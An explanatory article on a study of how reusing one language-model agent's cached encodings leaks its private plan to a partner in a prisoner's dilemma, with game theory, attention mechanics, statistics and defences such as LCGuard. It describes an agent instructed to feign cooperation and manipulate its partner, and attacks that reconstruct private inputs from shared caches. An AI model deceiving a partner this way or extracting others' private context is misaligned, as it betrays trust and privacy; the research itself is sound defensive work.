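# How leaking one language-model agent's private plan to its partner changes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

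## The game, the agents and what each keeps private

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. Social scientists and biologists have used the game to study cooperation since the 1950s, and computer scientists now use it to study agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

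To save time, the software that runs one language-model agent can reuse intermediate results from another agent's work, and those results can carry traces of text that only the other agent should see. In *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025), Bai and Eisner of Johns Hopkins University tested how such a leak affects cooperation between two agents, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. They had developed the sharing method to make multi-agent programs faster, and they used the game to look for unwanted side effects. When traces of Alice's private text reached Bob, he defected more often, most of all when Alice had a hidden instruction to defect. The paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

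Alice and Bob talk for two rounds, and then each decides once. This differs from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other.

### Why defection pays in a single game

The experiment uses the following payoffs, with Alice's points first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
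| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alice cooperates, Bob gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Alice defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Bob therefore does better by defecting whatever Alice does. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for Alice. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), defines one action as strictly dominating another when it gives the player a higher payoff against every possible choice by the others, as defection does here. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

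Knowing more about Alice does not help Bob make a better choice. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns him 3p points on average, and defecting earns him 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns him 1 + p more, which is between 1 and 2 points. If Bob cared only about his own points, he would defect with or without a leak. Learning Alice's secrets can change his choice only if he sometimes cooperates for another reason, such as a habit from training or a wish to return good treatment.

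Conversation does not change these payoffs. Economists call messages that bind nobody "cheap talk", and Tewolde and colleagues count it among the arrangements that cannot resolve a social dilemma, because defection still dominates after any exchange of promises. Talk can still matter to a player who wants to cooperate if its partner does. Bai and Eisner let the agents talk so that they could negotiate mutual cooperation, possibly by deception.

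The dominance argument assumes that Bob's choice is no evidence of Alice's. This is disputable when both agents run on the same language model, as Alice and Bob do. If Bob believed that Alice would match his choice with probability q, whichever choice he made, cooperating would earn him 3q on average and defecting q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating would be better once q exceeded 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should reason this way, but some language models do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for their similarity to the other player, and six of them moved from full defection at 0 per cent to full cooperation at 100 per cent. Bai and Eisner, however, do not mention in their prompts that Alice and Bob share a model.

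### What repetition would add

Repeated play changes the incentives because a player who defects in one round may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment with the game and found that their players did not always defect over a series of rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a one-shot version. Nash also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, which one can treat as having a fixed probability of ending after each round.

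A known last round undermines cooperation between players who care only about points. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect what happens next, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If another round is always possible, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the "grim trigger": cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one. If both players keep cooperating, each expects

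3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now takes 5 points in this round and 1 point in every later one, for an expected total of

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 4δ ≥ 2. The threshold is therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

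The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting against a cooperator. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from that defection and the payoff during punishment. At δ = 0.8, continued cooperation is worth 15 points and defection 9, so the threat of punishment deters defection. At δ = 0.25, the figures are 4 and about 5.3, so it does not. The threat is also credible, since a player who faces permanent defection would lose points by cooperating alone.

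Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. The threshold does seem to matter among human players. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where repetition could support it in equilibrium.

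None of these mechanisms operates between Alice and Bob, because their continuation probability is zero. The two rounds of talk earn no points, and neither agent has a record of the other's earlier choices. Neither retaliation for Alice's past moves nor experience of them can therefore explain a change in Bob's behaviour. His only information about Alice comes from the conversation and the leak.

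### What Alice and Bob write, and for whom

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer adds code that decides what text the model receives and what happens to its output. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the "harness" and define this kind of agent as the model plus its harness. Bai and Eisner ran both players, Alice and Bob, on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The two players differ in the text that the harness gives the model on each player's turn. An agent's text is private when the harness leaves it out of the other agent's input.

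| Stage | Text | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | System prompt | The agent that receives it |
| Planning | Private plan | The agent that writes it |
| Conversation, two rounds | Utterances | Both agents |
| Decision | Reflection and final choice | The agent that writes it |

Before the game, each agent receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that gives it a name, lists the payoffs and describes the stages to come. Bai and Eisner ran the game with three versions of Alice's prompt. The first contains only this basic information. The second adds that she must always cooperate, whatever Bob says or does, and the third adds that she must always defect. Both additions also ask her to win Bob's cooperation. The cooperative Alice should build trust, while the defecting Alice should talk naturally and "attempt to manipulate Bob into cooperating". Her open messages may therefore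 sound similar under either instruction, so Bob has little evidence of which Alice he faces if he reads only those messages.

Next, each agent receives a prompt to think through its strategy in a private plan, with a promise that the other participant will not see it. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. It lets the model work through a problem before acting, and the agent can draw on it for the rest of the game. Alice writes her plan with the system prompt in view, so the plan may repeat a hidden instruction. It may also contain reasoning that the instruction lacks. For example, an Alice with no hidden instruction may still weigh the case for betrayal.

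The agents converse through utterances, which are messages both can read. Alice speaks first in half of the games and Bob in the other half. Afterwards each agent privately reflects on the exchange and gives its decision, COOPERATE or DEFECT, in a fixed, machine-readable format. The outcome of interest is Bob's cooperation rate, the percentage of games in which he cooperates.

When Bob decides, he should have his own system prompt and plan, plus everything either agent said aloud. Alice's system prompt and plan should affect his decision only through what she chose to say.

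### How readily models cooperate by default

A leak can only change the behaviour of a player who is not already set on defecting, so the result depends on how Bob behaves without one. Bai and Eisner remark that Llama 3.1 8B "cooperates remarkably often". With no leak and no special instruction to Alice, Bob cooperated in 78 per cent of games. Meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) put human cooperation in one-shot games at about 37 per cent. Bai and Eisner suggest that the model's friendliness may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, but they did not test this.

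In single games, newer models defect more than the older GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a small Qwen3 model on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The recent models consistently chose defection most often in every game, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues tested a largely different set of nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and also found that, without any information about similarity, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

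The two studies set up the game differently, so the age of the models may not explain the whole gap. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, gave the two actions neutral labels and allowed no conversation. Bai and Eisner named the game, used the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect", and let the agents talk. Their system prompt lists the payoffs without telling the agent to maximise them, except in the version that orders Alice to defect. Any of these differences could raise cooperation, and no one has yet tested Llama 3.1 8B and the newer models on the same version of the game.

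Results from repeated games also suggest that newer models do not consistently cooperate less. Affonso tested 25 models in ten-round games with the same payoffs that Alice and Bob face, and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These extremes are not strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against scripted opponents. Across successive generations, the rate fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most models cooperated more than the human players.

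The same model can play very differently from one study to another. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of the model behind Alice and Bob, cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 22 per cent after its opponent had defected. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning, and it cooperated every time.

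This variation limits what can be inferred about other models from Bai and Eisner's prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used only Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. If a model already defects in nearly every game, a leak can barely lower its cooperation rate, so an unchanged rate would not show that the private text had stayed private. A model with different training might also respond to the leaked text differently, or even in the opposite direction. Bai and Eisner's work on mathematics problems gives some reason to expect this. Reusing computation between agents, with no further training, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in all three workflows they tried but raised that of Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, in all three.

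## How private text reaches the partner through a shared cache

In the leaked condition, Bob's model receives vectors (long lists of numbers) that the model computed for Alice's utterances while her system prompt and private plan were part of its input. Attention, the operation that relates each word to the words before it, makes these vectors depend on the private text, although Bob's model never receives the words of that text.

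### How a token's encoding comes to depend on earlier text

Llama 3.1 8B, like most language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one an initial vector. At this stage, the vector for "cooperate" is the same in an honest promise and in a lie. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector using information from earlier tokens.

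Let hₙ be the vector for the token at position n as it enters a layer. The layer computes three more vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KVCOMM*, a method for sharing computation between agents, write them as

qₙ = R(n) W_Q hₙ,  kₙ = R(n) W_K hₙ,  vₙ = W_V hₙ.

The three W's are tables of numbers that the model acquires in training, and R(n) is a rotation that marks the token's position. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the material filed under that label. To adjust token n, the layer compares its query with the key of every token m up to and including n, and turns the results into weights:

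aₙₘ = exp(qₙ · kₘ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₙ · kⱼ / √d).

Here d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all positions j from the start of the text to n. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then updates hₙ using the weighted sum of the values, Σₘ aₙₘ vₘ. If the weight from "cooperate" to an earlier "DEFECT" is 0.1, the value of "DEFECT" is multiplied by 0.1 in that sum.

The next layer computes its keys and values from the updated vectors, so from the second layer on, a token's keys and values reflect both the token and the text before it. A token's encoding is the set of its keys and values across all layers.

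Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. Adding text to the end of a prompt therefore leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, and the software can keep them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. For a single agent with a growing prompt, this saves time and gives the same result. The result can change when the software reuses a vector in a prompt that begins differently.

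### One sentence with two encodings

Suppose Alice's system prompt tells her to defect, and she plans to win Bob's trust first. She opens with "Let's both cooperate". The model's input on her turn contains the system prompt, the plan and the sentence so far. When the model processes "cooperate", the token's query can match keys from the order to defect or from the plan, which adds some of their values to the token's encoding.

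On Bob's turn, the software can supply Alice's sentence in either of two ways.

| | Baseline condition | Leaked condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's words** | "Let's both cooperate" | "Let's both cooperate" |
| **What Bob's model receives** | The text, which it encodes afresh | The encodings from Alice's turn |
| **Private text behind the encodings** | Bob's system prompt and plan | Alice's system prompt and plan |

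Bai and Eisner call the leaked version "choreographed", after their sharing method, Prompt Choreography. Bob cannot access Alice's private text directly in either condition. In the leaked condition, the encodings of her system prompt and plan sit in the same GPU memory as those of her utterances, but an attention mask, a rule about which tokens may attend to which, hides them from Bob's tokens. Bob gets only the encodings of what Alice said aloud, so her plan can influence him only through those. Other systems hand over the sender's entire cache, which can deliver private facts almost perfectly, as Cheng, Das and Ramnath found in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026).

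A mathematical result supports the claim that the two sets of vectors differ. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how a transformer is initialized and trained, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. The same sentence placed after two different private plans makes two different prompts, so its last token gets a different vector in each. The theorem covers the model's main vectors (the h's), not the keys and values, and it sets no minimum size for the difference. It also does not show that another agent's model would respond to the difference.

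Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt word for word from such vectors. It needs the vectors for every position in the prompt, and Bob's model does not have those for the private part. They argue that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt in principle, but they leave recovering the prompt efficiently from that vector to future work.

Ye and colleagues measured the keys and values of the same token after ten different opening texts and found that they shifted by very different amounts. They also observed that a token's encodings remain broadly similar across contexts, because each layer adds to the token's original vector instead of replacing it. This helps explain how Bob's model can make sense of a sentence it did not encode itself. The reused vectors mostly represent the words, with a trace of the context in which Alice wrote them.

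A person reading the transcript would not find that trace. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of agents that exchange internal states, lists this kind of contamination among the recurring engineering failures and notes that it can affect later turns "without a readable trace". Liu also estimates that one token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one of the model's internal vectors has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. That capacity is only an upper limit, and much of what a vector holds may be useless to the agent that receives it.

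### The leak as a loss of conditional independence

In an appendix, Bai and Eisner describe the difference with a graphical model, a diagram of random variables in which arrows show what each one directly depends on. Each message is a variable, and it depends on the messages that were in the model's input when the model wrote it. In the simplest case, Alice speaks once and Bob then replies. Five symbols are enough:

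- A is Alice's private text, meaning her system prompt and plan.
- U is the text of her utterance.
- E is the encoding of U from Alice's turn, which depends on both A and U.
- C is Bob's own private text.
- B is Bob's reply.

In the baseline condition, Bob's model computes its reply from U and C alone. Therefore

B ⊥ A | U, C,  which means  P(B | U, C, A) = P(B | U, C).

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", the vertical bar means "given", and P means probability. Once the words of the utterance and Bob's own text are fixed, Alice's private text does not affect the probability of any reply. Suppose Alice has orders to cooperate in one game and to defect in another, but says "Let's both cooperate" in both. Bob's model receives the same input each time. Its replies may still differ because the software picks words partly at random, but any given reply is equally likely in both games.

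In the leaked condition, the model computes B from E and C. Bob's reply is now independent of Alice's private text only given the encoding:

B ⊥ A | E, C,  but in general  P(B | U, C, A) ≠ P(B | U, C).

The two Alices say the same words but pass on different encodings, so the probabilities of Bob's replies can differ between the games. The inequality holds only "in general" because the difference between the encodings might not affect a model's output. Alice's private text can therefore influence Bob's replies through the cache, but only an experiment can show whether it has an important effect.

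In the baseline, Alice's instructions can affect Bob only through what she says. If her words are held fixed, changing her instructions has no effect on him.

### What engineers gain by sharing

Liu distinguishes systems that send the cache itself as a message, meant to carry richer information than text, from systems that reuse a cache to save computation. Prompt Choreography reuses its cache to save computation, and the leak is a side effect of that reuse.

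For each message, a model first encodes the input, which is called prefill, and then writes the output one token at a time, which is called decode. When several agents read the same messages, ordinary software repeats the prefill for each of them. Ye and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 430 milliseconds to prefill a 3,000-token prompt on one H100 GPU. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, the repeated work grows with the square of the number of agents. Existing software can reuse encodings when two prompts begin identically, a technique called prefix caching. This helps little between Alice and Bob, because their system prompts differ from the first line, which gives the agent's name.

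Bai and Eisner measured the savings on 30 competition mathematics problems, not on the prisoner's dilemma. They compared their method with a baseline that used prefix caching and made both versions produce the same text.

| Workflow | Speed-up to first token | Speed-up of whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in turns | 2.0 times | 1.036 times |
| Parallel solutions, then votes | 3.5 times | 1.031 times |
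| Parallel debate | 6.2 times | 1.027 times |

The wait for the first token of each message fell sharply, but total time improved by only about 3 per cent because the model spent most of its time writing. If a stage takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times faster. In the parallel debate, s was 6.2 and the whole run became 1.027 times faster, so f was about 3 per cent. Savings are larger when agents read a lot and write little. When Bai and Eisner varied the numbers of solutions and voters in the voting workflow, some configurations ran up to 2.2 times faster overall. Ye and colleagues, using their own method, cut the time to first token by a factor of up to 7.8 in a five-agent system.

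### Other ways in which a reused cache can disturb behaviour

An utterance rarely occupies the same position in two agents' prompts. If Alice's sentence starts at token 900 of her prompt and belongs at token 700 of Bob's, its keys carry the wrong position. The software corrects this by rotating each key again. Moving a token from position p to position p′ gives

R(p′ − p) R(p) W_K h = R(p′) W_K h.

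This is the key the token would have had at the new position with the same vector h. The correction matters because Ye and colleagues found that a wrong position can change a key far more than a different context does. But it does not reduce the leak, because h still depends on the text that preceded the sentence in Alice's prompt.

Reuse can also leave out context that the model would normally have. Bai and Eisner call this information blockage. It occurs when the model encodes messages separately and later uses them together, so the encoding of the later message contains nothing from the earlier one. They had Llama 3.1 8B encode two trivia questions independently and then answer both in one message. The model got both right in 56.4 per cent of cases with ordinary encoding and in 0.4 per cent with separate encodings. It gave only one answer each time. When the questions kept their usual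 order, it answered the second correctly in 61 per cent of cases and the first in 2 per cent. The experiment involved no private text, and the model had not been trained on such a cache.

Cache reuse can have a subtler effect on a model that chooses between other agents' answers. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the same four candidate answers as fresh text and as reused encodings with corrected positions. The judge picked the same candidate both times in only about 20 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the order of the answers. Random picks would have agreed 25 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues traced the problem to reuse weakening the attention between candidates, which the judge needs to compare them.

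In the baseline, Bob's model encodes Alice's words after his own system prompt and plan, so the encodings reflect his situation. In the leaked condition, they reflect Alice's situation instead. The leak therefore adds the influence of Alice's private text to these encodings and removes the influence of Bob's. It also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. If Bob's cooperation rate changes, the content of Alice's private text is one possible cause among several.

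### Closing the channel

The surest remedy is to pass on the text and discard the encodings. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering with shared caches, describes this as normal practice in text-based systems, where the receiving agent processes the message from the beginning and none of the sender's internal state carries over. Bai and Eisner's baseline condition does the same, so Alice's private text can affect Bob's reply only through what she says, though she may still reveal a secret that way.

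Re-encoding gives up some of the speed, but only messages written with private text in view need it. An agent can keep the encodings of its own private text, and all agents can share the encodings of a public document if the model encoded it with nothing private before it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model re-encodes one short utterance each time the turn changes. Bai and Eisner leave the developer to decide what to re-encode, and they warn that fine-tuning the model to imitate the baseline offers no strict guarantee against leaks.

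Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, try to keep the speed by cleaning the cache before an agent shares it. A small neural network alters the keys and values, and it learns to do so in competition with an adversary, a second network that tries to reconstruct each agent's private input from the altered caches. Let sᵢ be the private input of agent i, M the altered caches that the agents exchange, and y the correct output of their joint task. The adversary minimises its reconstruction loss,

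Lᵢ = E[−log p(sᵢ | M)],

where p is the probability that it assigns to the true private input and E is the average over examples. The loss is low when the adversary reconstructs well. The cleaning network minimises

L_task − β Σᵢ Lᵢ,  with  L_task = E[−log p(y | M)].

The cleaning network therefore does best when the caches support the task and the adversary fails. β sets the weight of privacy relative to the task. The minus sign comes from the training algorithm in *LCGuard*. The paper's summary equation has a plus sign, which would reward the cleaning network for leaking.

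Asif and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks in which agents hold sensitive information, and used a language model to judge whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for Alice and Bob, with four agents working in sequence on the PrivacyLens benchmark.

| Treatment of the cache | Successful attacks | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
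|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 75.5% | 0.835 |
| Random noise | 39.5% | 45.5% | 0.330 |
| LCGuard | 28.5% | 73.5% | 0.691 |

LCGuard stopped more attacks than random noise did and preserved far more of the agents' usefulness. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, agents using LCGuard took 28 per cent as long as they did when communicating in text, compared with 24 per cent for unprotected caches.

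The protection is partial, since more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. In a separate test, raising β from 0.25 to 2 reduced the attack success rate from 32 to 19.5 per cent, but helpfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.535. The success rate also depends on the attacker. With Qwen3-4B, it was 28.5 per cent for the weakest adversary and 36.5 per cent for the strongest. Asif and colleagues state that the method provides no formal privacy guarantee.

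Applying LCGuard to Alice and Bob would take further work. The version that Asif and colleagues describe alters the keys and values of the final layer, but Bob's model uses those of every layer. They also tested whether an adversary could recover private text, but not whether a cleaned cache still changes a partner's choices. An adversary might fail to reconstruct Alice's plan from a cache that still contains information about whether she intends to defect.

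## How the leak changed the partner's choices

Bai and Eisner measured the leak's effect by playing each game twice, once in the baseline condition and once in the leaked condition, and comparing Bob's two decisions. Both runs started from the same private text, so a difference between Bob's decisions could not be due to a change in Alice's plan.

### How the paired games worked

Bai and Eisner first ran a full baseline game, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both agents. For the leaked game, they loaded the same system prompts and private plans into the cache instead of letting the agents write new plans. The agents then talked and made their choices again. The model generates its words partly at random, so the second conversation could differ from the first even if the leak had no effect.

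They did this for all three versions of Alice's prompt: no explicit strategy, always cooperate, and always defect. They set aside 500 games for evaluation and had Alice speak first in half of them. Bob's opening message can draw on Alice's encodings only if she has already spoken, but the paper does not give separate results for the two speaking orders.

The widths of the published intervals are consistent with 500 pairs for each version of the prompt, but a few games seem to be missing. With exactly 500 games, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2 per cent, and several of the published rates, such as 78.3 per cent, are not. Some agents may have failed to give a decision in the required format. The calculations in this section use 500 pairs, and a few missing games would barely change them.

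### McNemar's test for paired outcomes

Each pair of games has one of four outcomes. The letters stand for the number of pairs with each outcome.

| | Bob cooperates with the leak | Bob defects with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob cooperates in the baseline** | a | b |
| **Bob defects in the baseline** | c | d |

The a and d pairs show no change. If the leak had no effect, a pair that did change would be as likely to fall under b as under c, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than such tosses would usually produce. Its statistic is

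Q = (b − c)² / (b + c).

In a large sample with no real effect, Q exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. The change in Bob's cooperation rate is (c − b)/n, where n is the total number of pairs.

Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, explains the idea with twins, one of whom receives a treatment before both take a test. Pairs in which both twins pass or both fail don't show whether the treatment helps. In his invented data, only the treated twin passes in 9 pairs and only the untreated twin passes in 2. Q is then 49/11, or about 4.5, which is above the threshold. A common correction reduces it to 36/11, or about 3.3, which is below the threshold. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of approximating them. The probability that eleven tosses split 9 to 2, or more unevenly, is 134/2048, or 6.5 per cent.

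Bai and Eisner used an exact version of the McNemar test, described by Fay and Lumbard in *Exact McNemar (Paired Binary) Test with Difference in Proportions*, that also gives a confidence interval for the change in the rate. Exact tests of this kind tend to produce fewer false positives than allowed. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the standard exact test had a false-positive rate only slightly above 3 per cent, against a permitted 5 per cent, even with 100 pairs.

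### Bob's cooperation rates

Bob cooperated less often with the leak under all three versions of Alice's prompt.

| Alice's instruction | Baseline | Leaked | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit strategy | 78.3% | 63.9% | −14.4 | −20.7 to −9.6 |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | −9.5 | −14.2 to −4.2 |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | −26.1 | −30.9 to −18.9 |

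None of the intervals includes zero. Bai and Eisner do not publish b and c, but the defection rates set a minimum for Q, because a pair can change only if Bob defected in one of its two games. With a cooperating Alice, he defected in 12.3 per cent of baseline games and 21.8 per cent of leaked games, so at most 34.1 per cent of pairs, or about 170, can have changed. Bob's cooperation fell by 9.5 points, so b exceeded c by about 48 and Q was at least 13. The same reasoning gives a minimum Q of about 18 for an Alice with no explicit strategy and 42 for a defecting Alice. Chance is a poor explanation for any of the three falls.

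The order of the two smaller falls is less certain. Bai and Eisner note that the fall was smallest when Alice was told to cooperate, "as one might expect". It was 4.9 points smaller than the fall with no explicit strategy, but the combined uncertainty in the two estimates is about ±7.5 points.

### The difference between a cooperating and a defecting Alice

Even without a leak, Bob responded to something in Alice's words, since he cooperated 14.9 percentage points more often when she cooperated than when she defected. With the leak, this gap grew to 31.5 points. Bai and Eisner don't report these gaps, which are calculated from the table. Combining the intervals, and treating the two sets of games as independent, gives an increase of roughly 9 to 24 points.

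The larger gap suggests that the content of Alice's private text mattered. If reused encodings had only confused the model and lowered cooperation by the same number of points in every game, the gap would have stayed at 14.9.

But a uniform disturbance doesn't have to lower every cooperation rate by the same number of percentage points, because a rate near 100 per cent has less room to move than one near 50 per cent. Bob's odds of cooperating, which are his cooperation rate divided by his defection rate, allow for this.

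| Alice's instruction | Baseline odds | Leaked odds | Leaked odds as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit strategy | 3.61 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Always cooperate | 7.13 | 3.59 | 0.50 |
| Always defect | 2.68 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The leak roughly halved the odds that Bob cooperated in the first two cases and cut them to a third when Alice had orders to defect. If it had halved them there too, Bob would have cooperated with the defecting Alice in about 57 per cent of games instead of 46.7 per cent, and the gap would have been about 21 points. A disturbance unrelated to the plan's content could therefore explain some of the growth in the gap. It explains the rest less well, but the evidence on the odds scale is borderline. The odds ratios of 0.50 and 0.33 differ by about 1.95 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

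The leak made Bob less likely to cooperate with an Alice whose private instructions commit her to cooperating. Bai and Eisner suggest that a friendly Bob becomes more self-interested when he detects that Alice is considering defection, which may come up in her plan even if she rejects it. They then leaked the system prompt and the plan separately to examine this idea.

Alternatively, any unfamiliar input may make a model cooperate less. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between two copies of Mistral Large, both instructed to be cooperative. The pair cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time when they exchanged no messages, wrote in English or sent their own numbers. When software inserted random numbers as the messages, cooperation fell to 61 per cent with decimal numbers and 57 per cent with hexadecimal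 ones. Across the study's four models and four games, the researchers found no link between the particular random numbers an agent received and its choice in a one-shot game. Meaningless input can therefore lower cooperation. However, those numbers were visible text, and a reused cache may disturb a model differently.

### What the leak cost Alice and gained Bob

The cooperation rates also show how the leak changed the rewards for deception. Suppose that Alice always obeys her instruction and that Bob cooperates with probability p. Alice averages 3p points if she cooperates and 1 + 4p if she defects. Bob averages 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p points if Alice cooperates and 1 − p if she defects.

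Putting in Bob's measured rates gives the following scores.

| Condition | Alice cooperates: Alice, Bob | Alice defects: Alice, Bob | Alice's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.63, 3.25 | 3.91, 0.27 | 1.28 |
| Leaked | 2.35, 3.44 | 2.87, 0.53 | 0.52 |

Alice still benefited from defecting with the leak, but her advantage fell by more than half. Bob cooperated in nearly three-quarters of baseline games, where Alice could hide her intention behind friendly words, but in fewer than half of games with the leak.

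Honesty would give Alice a higher payoff than defection only if Bob treated honest and defecting Alices even more differently. If he cooperated with an honest Alice in 78.2 per cent of games, as he did with the leak, he would have to cooperate with a defecting Alice in fewer than about 34 per cent. The gap between the two rates must exceed 33 percentage points, and it must be larger still if Bob ever cooperates with a defecting Alice.

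Bob scored more with the leak against both the cooperating and the defecting Alice, because he defected more often and defection always earns him more than cooperation. His higher score is therefore not evidence that he understood her plan, since he would also have gained by defecting more often at random. The players' combined score fell by 0.10 points with the cooperating Alice and by 0.78 with the defecting one.

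The assumption that Alice obeys her orders is nearly correct. In a separate test of 100 games, she cooperated 98 to 100 per cent of the time when ordered to cooperate and 0 to 2 per cent when ordered to defect. A similar calculation for an Alice with no explicit strategy would require the number of games in which both agents cooperated, which Bai and Eisner do not report.

### Training the model to behave as if nothing had leaked

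Bai and Eisner then tried to restore Bob's normal behaviour while keeping the shared cache. They recorded baseline games and fine-tuned the model to produce the same messages when it used leaked encodings. They used 400 games for training and another 100 for development.

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens that the agents wrote in a baseline game, and let Eₜ be the encodings available to the model when it predicts xₜ in the leaked version. Training reduces the loss

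L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | Eₜ),

which is low when the model gives the baseline's words a high probability. Because nothing leaked in the baseline games, any trace of Alice's secrets in the encodings is useless for predicting Bob's replies in them. The training therefore rewards the model for ignoring that trace.

To keep training cheap, Bai and Eisner used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original tables of numbers unchanged and learns a small addition to them. For a table W, the adapted version is

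W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. Bai and Eisner set r to 64 and α to 32. The method trained less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters. They had chosen these settings on a mathematics workflow, so they had not tuned them to the game.

| Alice's instruction | Baseline | Leaked | Leaked, after fine-tuning | 95% interval for the remaining change from baseline (points) |
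|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit strategy | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% | −6.1 to +4.4 |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% | −6.0 to +2.8 |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% | −8.1 to +3.7 |

Fine-tuning reversed most of the fall in each case. The gap between how Bob treated a cooperating Alice and a defecting one shrank from 31.5 to 15.6 points, close to the baseline's 14.9. Alice's gain from defecting rose again to about 1.2 points.

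All three intervals for the remaining change include zero, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Each extends to a fall of at least 6 points, and all three estimates are below the baseline.

The effect of fine-tuning looks more like a reversal of the leak's effect than a general increase in cooperation. It multiplied Bob's odds of cooperating by about 2.5 when Alice defected, which is where the leak had reduced his cooperation most, and by about 1.5 when she cooperated. The training might still have raised cooperation in general, because Bob cooperates in most of the baseline games that the model learned to imitate. Fine-tuning the baseline version on the same games would help test this. Bai and Eisner ran that control for a story-writing task, where the extra training did not help, but they report no such control for the prisoner's dilemma.

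Bai and Eisner acknowledge that fine-tuning does not guarantee privacy. The encodings still depend on Alice's private text, and the training only discourages the model from using that text in games like those it was trained on. In a separate test, fine-tuning did not undo a shift in Bob's predictions about Alice.

### Changed conversations and a possible second leak

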